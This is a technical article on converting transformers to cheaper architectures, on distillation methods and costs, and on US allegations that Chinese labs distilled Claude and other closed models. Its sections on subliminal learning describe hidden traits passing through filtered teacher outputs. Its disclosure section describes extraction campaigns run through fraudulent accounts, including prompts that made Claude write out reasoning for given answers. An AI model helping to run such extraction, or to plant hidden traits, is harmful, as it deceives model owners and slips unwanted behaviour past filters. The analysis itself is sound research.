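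| OPAL (2026) | Qwen3-4B | 3 billion | about 0.01% | – | Mathematics average: 81.1 → 67.6 |

The scores come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. MOHAWK looks better than LoLCATs in the table mainly because its six tests do not include MMLU. The shares of pre-training are more informative. The largest conversion used about a thirtieth as many tokens as the original model's pre-training, and LoLCATs used a few millionths.

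### What conversion loses

The running state has a fixed size, so the program has to store a growing text in the same space. Suppose each feature vector has two numbers and each value is a single number. The first token has the feature vector (1, 0) and the value 5, and the second has (0, 1) and the value 9. The state S is then (5, 9), z is (1, 1), and the query (1, 0) returns exactly the first token's value, 5.

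Adding a third token with the feature vector (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10 changes S to (11, 17) and z to (1.6, 1.8). The same query now returns 11 ÷ 1.6, or about 6.9, and the program cannot recover the 5 from the state. With 128 numbers in each feature vector, at most 128 keys can be fully distinct, so some interference is unavoidable in any longer text. Softmax attention avoids this because its cache holds each key and value separately, and the exponential can give nearly all the weight to one close match.

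Fading out old information protects recent tokens but makes distant ones harder to retrieve. *On-the-Fly Adaptive Distillation of Transformer to Dual-State Linear Attention* (Ro, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2 7B with a version converted to a gated form of linear attention. The original often attended to tokens far back in the text, while the converted version attended mostly to the most recent ones. The paper proposes keeping two states per layer, one initialized to preserve old information and another for recent tokens. SUPRA's default fading rule cuts a token's influence to about 0.03 percent or less after 2,048 more tokens. On questions about research papers, with 8,192 tokens of context, Mistral 7B scored 33.6 and its SUPRA version scored 17.1.

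Average scores can hide this loss. Moudgil and colleagues' model nearly matched its teacher's perplexity, but its score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 42.1 to 32.7. In about 80 percent of Lambada passages, the last word has already appeared, so a model that can retrieve it from earlier in the passage has a large advantage.

Raje and colleagues tested recall by hiding items in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens and asking models to retrieve them. Qwen2.5 7B found all of them. The version converted with RADLADS found 0.1 percent, and its score on grade-school arithmetic problems fell from 91.9 to 27.4. Raje and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so an independent replication would be useful, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to their choice of settings. A converted model can therefore do well on short multiple-choice tests but fail at the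 long tasks it was converted to handle.

### Keeping some attention layers

The usual response is a hybrid, which keeps ordinary attention in a few layers. Those layers can still look up any earlier token exactly, while the others save memory. When Bick and colleagues kept four of Phi-1.5's 24 attention layers, the hybrid averaged 66.0 on five tests, compared with 65.1 for full conversion and 67.2 for the original. Spreading the four layers through the model worked better than putting them all at the beginning or the end.

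Hybrids do not always recover the original model's recall. In the same hidden-item tests, Zebra-Llama-8B, a hybrid from 2025, found 68 percent of the items, while its teacher found nearly all of them. HypeNet-5B, a 2026 hybrid converted from Qwen3-4B, found 58 percent. Its mathematics average was 6.4, compared with 58.5 for Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off.

Raje and colleagues argue that the training text is part of the problem. During ordinary distillation, the student is trained on text written by people or the teacher, but in use it has to continue from its own output. One odd word changes the running state, which affects every later word, and the student has not been trained to recover. Some converted models repeat themselves or write unrelated prose.

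OPAL therefore adds a long phase of on-policy training, which uses 2 billion tokens, two thirds of the total. The student first trains on 100 million tokens of matching hidden states and 900 million of ordinary distillation. In the on-policy phase, it writes its own answers and trains to match the teacher's probabilities at each position. The answers start at 512 tokens and double in length each time progress stalls, up to 32,000.

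A controlled comparison supports this explanation. After training on 400 million tokens in this phase, the model solved 33.3 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Versions trained instead on existing text or on the teacher's writing solved about 17 percent.

The finished OPAL model keeps 9 of Qwen3-4B's 36 attention layers. It matched the original at finding hidden items, missing 0.4 percent in the hardest condition. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, it scored 92.0 against the original's 96.4. The loss was larger on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, the converted model solved 52.5 percent on a single attempt and the original solved 73.8 percent. On the 2025 AIME, the original solved 63.7 percent, and the paper gives both 40.4 and 35.0 percent for the converted model in different tables. The converted model retained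 87 percent of the original's performance on a group of short common-sense and knowledge tests. A second conversion, of the 7-billion-parameter MiMo, lost less, averaging 72.2 in mathematics against the original's 77.3.

In return, the hybrid needs about a quarter as much memory for cache and state at 128,000 tokens and runs about twice as fast when serving many users at once. The remaining attention layers still use more memory as the text gets longer. Ro and colleagues let the operator choose the balance between attention and linear layers while the model is running. Their system prepares a linear replacement for each layer in advance, ranks the layers by how much replacing them harms the model, and replaces the least sensitive ones when the chips run short of memory.

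None of these models is clearly better than the one it came from, apart from small gains on individual tests. Conversion lets developers use an existing ability with fewer computing resources. To make a stronger model, a developer still has to train the converted weights further or start again.

### Three other changes of form

Besides changing attention, a developer can prune a model by removing layers or parts of layers that contribute little, then distill from the full-size model to recover lost performance. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia cut a 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion and 4 billion. Each smaller model needed up to 40 times fewer training tokens than one trained from scratch.

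A dense model, which uses all its weights on every token, can also be converted into a mixture of experts, which uses only some. The engineer makes several copies of a feed-forward layer, adds a small router that picks which copies process each token, and trains the model further so that the copies become different. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki et al., 2022) did this with T5 language models. The enlarged models clearly beat their dense counterparts on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, after extra training that used about half the original pre-training compute. This conversion takes much more compute than replacing attention, but it adds capacity and can improve the model.

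The third change is to a diffusion language model, which starts with a masked passage and fills in many positions over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models* (Gong et al., 2025) converted GPT-2 and Llama 2 models using fewer than 200 billion tokens, under a tenth of the 2 trillion in Llama 2's pre-training, and reported results competitive with the originals.

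### Why conversion needs the weights

Every conversion described so far starts from a copy of the original's weights. SUPRA uses nothing else from the original. The methods with a teacher also record what happens inside the original as it processes text. MOHAWK, LoLCATs and OPAL all use the outputs of individual layers or blocks. MOHAWK and OPAL also use the original's full next-token probabilities, and MOHAWK uses its attention matrices as well.

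An outsider can do all of this with an open-weight model but not with a closed one, because neither an API nor fine-tuning on the owner's servers lets a customer replace layers or read internal values.

A conversion method can avoid copying the original model's weights but still need to read its internal values. *Attention Bridge* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains a Mamba student from random weights, with the original model as its teacher. Small networks, discarded after training, translate the student's internal vectors into the form of the teacher's keys and queries, and training reduces the difference between the two. In an image-recognition experiment that used 1 percent of the usual training pictures, the student reached 27.8 percent accuracy, compared with 20.4 percent when it learned only from the teacher's outputs and 11.2 percent with no teacher.

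Weights are therefore the bottleneck for this route, at least for models of the sizes in these papers. The methods are public, the training text is ordinary, and several of the conversions cost less than a good laptop. More chips or data would not let a developer convert a model whose weights it does not have. The owner of a closed model can convert it to make it cheaper to run, but an outsider who wants similar abilities in a cheaper architecture has to train another model on the closed model's outputs.

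## Training a new model on another model's outputs

Of the three routes, only distillation is open to a developer that cannot get the weights. Researchers have tried to recover the weights of production models by querying them, but have obtained only small parts. The student model usually starts from another model that has already been pre-trained.

### What the student learns from

Suppose the teacher has to continue "Tomorrow will be" and its vocabulary contains only three tokens. It gives "sunny" a probability of 0.70, "cloudy" 0.25 and "wet" 0.05. The student starts by giving them probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20.

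In logit distillation, the student receives all three of the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, write the loss, the quantity that training reduces, as:

loss = −τ² Σ p_T(a) log p_S(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, which the program computes after dividing all the logits by τ, the temperature. Reducing this loss has the same effect as reducing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

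KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(a) log [p_T(a) ÷ p_S(a)]

With τ = 1, the loss in the example is 0.951 and the divergence is 0.205. The difference, 0.746, depends only on the teacher, so training cannot change it. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. At τ = 2, the teacher's probabilities become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14, so the less likely tokens have more influence on the student. Busbridge and colleagues got their best students at τ = 1.

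In output distillation, the student receives only the token that the teacher picked. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of fine-tuning, where x is that token:

loss = −log p_S(x)

If the teacher wrote "sunny", nothing in the text shows that "cloudy" was five times as likely as "wet". The table gives the push that one training step exerts on the student's logit for each token:

| What the student receives | "sunny" | "cloudy" | "wet" |
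|---|---|---|---|
| All three probabilities | +0.30 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| The text "sunny" (70% of the time) | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| The text "cloudy" (25%) | −0.40 | +0.60 | −0.20 |
| The text "wet" (5%) | −0.40 | −0.40 | +0.80 |

The average of the last three rows, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the first row. Training on text therefore moves the student in the right direction on average, but with a lot of noise, and a developer without the probabilities can partly compensate by using more text.

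Developers who distil from a closed model normally have to train on its text, because the service returns only text and, at best, a short list of probabilities. Logit distillation also requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens. For models from different families, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared probabilities only for the tokens that both vocabularies shared. Output distillation avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's text into its own tokens.

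### Other jobs for a teacher

A teacher model can also help a student that never trains on the teacher's answers. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) note in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write training data, filter pre-training text, label which of two answers is better, and judge other models' work.

A developer can start with very few examples to write new problems. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) took ten factual questions with their answers, showed ChatGPT five at a time and asked for similar ones, collecting 6,000 this way. A developer can also clean data by having the teacher read each document and reject the poor ones.

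Grading takes more care, because a model's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, describes using an older model, DeepSeek-V3, to compare pairs of answers to the same request. DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order, and discarded pairs whose average scores were too close. It used the remaining 66,000 pairs to train a reward model, which then scored R1's answers to general requests during reinforcement learning.

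A customer can get all of this help from a closed service through ordinary requests. The student's training data may then contain few or none of the teacher's own answers, so the help is harder to trace.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, which the OPAL conversions used, the student writes and the teacher scores. In Tang and colleagues' version, the student receives the first 64 tokens of a document and continues it. The teacher then computes its own probabilities at every position of the student's text, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence:

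KL(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ p_S(a) log [p_S(a) ÷ p_T(a)]

The student's probabilities now weight the sum, so an error counts for more if the student is likely to make it. A version from the American company Thinking Machines Lab takes less compute and uses only the token the student wrote. The reward for that token is log p_T − log p_S. In the weather example, the reward is −1.39 for "wet" and +0.56 for "sunny".

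Reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole attempt, while a teacher model can score every token. A 2,000-token attempt then gets 2,000 scores, which show where it went wrong. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a survey of developers' technical reports, cites Alibaba's finding that training its small Qwen3 models by on-policy distillation took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

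Several developers now use the method to combine specialists. They make copies of one model, train each by reinforcement learning in a single field such as mathematics or coding, and distil all of them into one student. According to Hugging Face, DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash were made this way, and Nvidia used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually the same size as the student. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used one model as both teacher and student. It put a hint in the teacher's prompt and trained the student to behave the same way without the hint.

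In all these cases the developer holds the teacher's weights, which makes the method much easier. The teacher has to score the student's text throughout training, because that text changes as the student learns. Someone with the weights can run the teacher once over a finished text and get the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. An API that returns probabilities normally gives them only for the tokens in the model's own answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes a substitute that works from text alone, but it lacks the teacher's score for each token.

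### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023, many people in the industry thought that cheap imitation would soon erase closed models' lead. Gudibande and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. In the first evaluations, crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best fine-tuned models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

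On tests of knowledge, coding and problem-solving, however, the student models did no better than the base models they came from, and sometimes did worse. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers in ChatGPT's style, and crowdworkers often missed the factual errors in them. Using a larger base model improved the results, but adding more imitation data did not.

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked far better. Training on about 100,000 general conversations had not improved the students' scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, but training on the 6,000 generated questions and answers brought them close to ChatGPT's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need an enormous and much more varied dataset, and that open-source developers would gain more from building better base models.

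Reasoning models changed the picture, because their text includes the working as well as the answer. DeepSeek trained R1 by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, then fine-tuned open-weight Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, that makes 4 billion tokens, about 27 times the largest dataset in the 2023 study. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives these results for the Qwen students:

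| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student scored 91 percent as high as the teacher on AIME and 87 percent as high on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The smallest student scored 86 percent as high as the teacher on MATH, but only about nine points above guessing on GPQA.

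The size comparison is slightly misleading in R1's favor, because R1 stores 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion on each token. Even the largest student in the table has about a twentieth as many parameters as R1 has in total.

Whether these students learned from text or from probabilities matters because a closed model normally provides only text. Epoch AI states in a note that the students had access to R1's probabilities. But Hugging Face describes plain fine-tuning on R1's text, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) also reports that DeepSeek transferred the reasoning through a fine-tuning dataset. The students very probably learned from text alone. If so, an outsider could do the same with any model that shows its full reasoning, which gives developers a reason to hide it.

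According to the same analysis, DeepSeek found that the distilled models did better than small models it trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's answers can extend the range of problems a model solves. A small model may almost never find a good line of reasoning by trial and error, but it can learn from one that a larger model has found.

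Very little data can be enough to start changing a student model. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on fewer than 920 examples, and it beat both its base model and versions trained only by reinforcement learning. The student used logical connectives more often, tried more than one approach to a problem, and commented more on its own progress.

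These habits could also be called style, so the newer results are more consistent with the 2023 study than they first appear. Copying ChatGPT's confident tone did not help a student model recall facts it had never learned, but a habit of checking each step helps with mathematics that the base model already knows. The base models had also improved, as Gudibande and colleagues had recommended.

Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student costs only about $1,070 under the earlier assumptions, not counting the cost of running the teacher, because Alibaba had already paid to pre-train the base model. Training each of DeepSeek's students required the weights of a good open model, but not R1's weights.

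### How much compute a teacher saves

In April 2026, after Anthropic had accused three Chinese developers of distilling from Claude, Epoch AI examined how much more compute a developer would need to match a distilled model's test scores without distillation. The models distilled from R1 would have needed several times as much pre-training compute to reach their GPQA scores, and multiple orders of magnitude more to reach their MATH scores.

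The saving varies so much between the two tests that it is a poor guide to general ability, so Epoch AI also looked for cases in which a model had kept most of its abilities across many fields. One was Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. Epoch AI also looked at OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

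From this, Epoch AI concluded that distillation may reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad set of tasks and by far more on narrow ones. It called the evidence patchy and the conclusion weak. Olmo 3 saved tokens and the mini models saved parameters, and neither saving converts neatly into compute. Epoch guessed that distillation reduces a tenfold compute disadvantage but does not eliminate it.

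Its caveats also matter to anyone who hopes to copy a frontier model:

- Small students lose ability. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of skills.
- Students may do better on popular tests than in general use. OpenAI's mini models are often worse at recalling facts.
- The owner of a frontier model can keep it private or sell it only to chosen customers.
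- A model that has to reason in many different environments probably still needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own.

Experiments with a fixed budget support the distinction between narrow and broad copying. *ReAD* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distilled a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into an 8-billion-parameter one, targeting one ability at a time. For the abilities that improved most, going from 20 million to 80 million tokens helped more than going from 80 million to 150 million, while the damage to other abilities grew. A developer that wants one skill can therefore stop early, but one that wants a good general model has to train many skills and keep them from interfering with each other.

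### When a teacher beats ordinary training

A developer that is pre-training a student from scratch faces a different decision: whether to use a teacher at all. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion training tokens. With the usual approximation for compute, the full cost of distillation is:

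compute ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's parameter counts. D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and D_T is the number the teacher was pre-trained on. The three terms are the compute used to train the student, to run the teacher over the student's training text, and to pre-train the teacher.

Suppose a student model with 7 billion parameters trains on a trillion tokens, and its teacher has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10^23, and training the teacher takes 6.3 × 10^24. A developer that downloads an open-weight teacher doesn't have to train it, which avoids by far the largest use of compute. But running the teacher still takes over three times as much compute as training the student. With the same compute and no teacher, the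 developer could train the student on 4.3 trillion tokens of ordinary text, so the teacher has to improve the student by more than a fourfold increase in data would.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. If the developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary training always produces a better student for the same total compute. With enough data, ordinary training matches or beats distillation even when the teacher already exists, because the student can learn as much as its size allows directly from the text.

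A better teacher does not always produce a better student. In simplified form, Busbridge and colleagues' law for the student's error in predicting text is:

L_S = L_T + g × (A ÷ N_S^α + B ÷ D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's error, and A, B, α, β and γ are constants fitted to the experiments. The second part of the formula measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. The factor g rises as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. If a stronger teacher lowers L_T by 0.10 but raises the imitation error by 0.15, the student's error rises by 0.05. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well the student can learn as well as on its size, so a weak student often does best with a middling teacher.

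The law covers logit distillation during pre-training on English web text with fairly small models, so it is a good guide for a developer deciding how to use an open-weight teacher. It does not let the developer estimate what it takes to copy a closed model's reasoning, because in that case the student is already pre-trained and the teacher supplies only text.

### Hidden traits and shared weights

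A teacher's text can also transmit traits that no reader would find in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often named the owl. This worked only when the student and the teacher shared a base model.

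Abilities can pass the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6 percent accuracy, then used it as the teacher. The student, a copy of the original Qwen model, trained only on the teacher's answers to general instructions. Its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points, and in a second version by 32.5 points, to 59.8 percent. The accuracy of a Nemotron student, which had a different base, went from 9.8 percent to 9.5 percent.

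Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights and mostly disappeared when they changed the student's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. Feng and colleagues also saw very little transfer with full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples. The student named the teacher's favourite animal, the cat, 3 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for the smallest LoRA. But transfer was stronger when they added data, and Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small model after full fine-tuning, so it is not just an artifact of LoRA.

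The rule about a shared base also has exceptions. Tang and colleagues found transfer between small models from different families, though it was much weaker. When the student and teacher were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of the students picked up the trait more strongly than any untreated student, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14 percent did, typically by 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), however, found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

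A student model that shares its teacher's base weights can thus pick up traits from the teacher's text that a student with a different base mostly would not. This is a poor way to teach a skill on purpose, since direct training on letter counting works far better. More practically, when a developer fine-tunes an open model on text from a related model, the open model may pick up unwanted traits that no filter catches. A developer who distils from a closed model with a different base has much less reason to worry about this effect and much less to gain from it.

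### Inkling and its open-weight teacher

Thinking Machines Lab released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, after training it from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion on each token, so its pre-training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token.

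According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical guides to language models, Thinking Machines started post-training by fine-tuning Inkling on synthetic data that Kimi K2.5 and other open-weight models had written. Reinforcement learning came next and used the bulk of the compute for this phase, with the model making more than 30 million attempts at tasks. The synthetic data gave the model a reasonable starting point for those attempts.

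Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5's weights, so it also kept that model's size and design. Thinking Machines used only text from Kimi K2.5, so it could choose its own architecture and include audio, but it had to pay for pre-training. It did not strictly need Kimi's weights to get the text, but Moonshot had released them (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026), so anyone with enough chips could run the model without an account that Moonshot might close.

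The student model, Inkling, later outranked its teacher Kimi K2.5 on at least one test. It scored 1257 to Kimi's 1185 on Design Arena, where people compare web applications without knowing which model built them. The ranking covers only one kind of work and comes from Inkling's own announcement. It also doesn't show how much Kimi's text contributed to the result, though the contribution was probably small compared with that of Inkling's own pre-training and reinforcement learning.

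Thinking Machines plans to post-train its next model only on data it produces itself, without outside teachers, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*. In November it announced a successor to Inkling, Inkling 2 Small. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) describes a better pipeline for synthetic coding data and a grader that judged both how the model approached a problem and whether its code passed the tests. A company with a capable model of its own can use it to generate training data and to grade answers.

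## How much distillation has contributed to Chinese models

Thinking Machines got its synthetic data from open-weight models. Since early 2026, Anthropic and the US government have accused Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of using fraudulent accounts to distill from closed American models. If distillation produced most of these developers' progress, competitors can approach the frontier without the leading models' weights, and guarding those weights does little to stop them. There is good evidence that the developers collected a lot of text from the American models, but much less evidence of how much it improved their own.

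### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) reports that three Chinese developers had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it alleges that the developers used resellers, which run large networks of accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes.

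| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Multi-step coding, use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for almost 80 percent of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for under 1 percent. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out reasoning that might have led to it. This produces worked examples even when the service hides the model's real chain of thought.

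Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The post describes these methods but does not include the logs, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. But the post is detailed, and Anthropic is well placed to know who used its service. It knows much less about what the developers did with the text. Anthropic claims that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no measurement. It also competes with these developers and supports export controls on chips.

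In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba and called that campaign the largest it had found. Alibaba had not responded when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported the accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader claim in a joint advisory. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

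The agencies base this conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much effort the developers put in, which is a poor measure of how much their models improved.

Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile with its claims. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed:

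| American model on the list | Release | Next DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 revision, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 revision, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | R1 revision, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
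| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1, later that month |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the names of any OpenAI models. The first could be GPT-4o mini (July 2024) or GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025), and the second is presumably GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025). At most three of the twelve entries could therefore have contributed to the original V3 and R1. Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly used them.

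These errors do not refute the allegation. DeepSeek kept revising both models through 2025, and the agencies may have meant the whole series. But the original V3 and R1 were the ones that persuaded many people that a Chinese developer could approach the frontier cheaply, and nine of the listed models came out too late to have contributed to them.

The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. But that figure is for the original V3, so data from later American models could not have added to its cost.

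The lists for other developers contain similar oddities. MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, but its alleged teachers include Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could run without an account.

### Replies from Beijing and the companies

China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless the next day, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, accused Washington of double standards, and threatened countermeasures if the US used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman credited China's progress to the country's own scientific strength.

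The developers have said much less. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. AP got no immediate response from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI for its article *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

The charge of double standards is partly fair, because distillation is an ordinary technique that American developers also use on Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, trained on text from Kimi K2.5. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites Cursor's Composer 2 as another example, although Cursor reused Kimi's weights instead of distilling from its text. But both companies used a model that Moonshot had released to the public, whereas Anthropic's complaint is about access through false accounts and in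 breach of its terms of service.

Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* objects that the advisory provided no evidence. The advisory names models and skills, but readers can't verify them.

### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

The most specific allegation concerns Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (Willison, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own tests, the model mostly beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but lost to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

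Six days after the announcement, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). He said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The September advisory repeated the allegation and called the amount of Fable data significant. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence.

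Fable came out too late to have contributed much, if anything, to K3's pre-training. Anthropic released Fable on July 1, only 15 days before K3, according to ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026). Fable's system card is dated June 9, but even someone with access from that day would have had just over five weeks, and pre-training a model as large as K3 normally takes months.

A late round of fine-tuning was possible. Collecting 20 billion tokens in ten days requires about 23,000 tokens a second. If the service generates 50 tokens a second for each request, a developer needs about 460 requests running at once, which is few for a network with thousands of accounts. If K3 uses 100 billion of its parameters on each token, fine-tuning it on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about eight hours on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier.

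Moonshot could therefore have used Fable to improve a nearly finished model, but it would have had little time left for reinforcement learning afterward. Data from earlier Claude models could have contributed more, since Moonshot was using Claude months before Fable existed, according to Anthropic's February disclosure.

### What outsiders have measured

Most of the independent evidence about K3 comes from asking the model to identify itself. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. In a later test, reported in the post *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, prompting K3 to act as Claude did not change its style or behavior. K3 ordinarily behaved like Claude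 on the test's safety questions, but so did other Western frontier models. The post suggests that any Claude text in K3's training data had merged into its normal character.

Other Chinese models gave this kind of answer before K3. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a study, led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that used prompts designed to get past models' standard answers about themselves. In response, Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator.

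These answers are decent evidence that the training data contained text from American models. But developers may have picked up that text by collecting web pages in bulk, since people post many conversations with ChatGPT and Claude online. The answers also don't show how much the data helped, because a model can learn to call itself Claude from a small number of examples without getting any better at coding.

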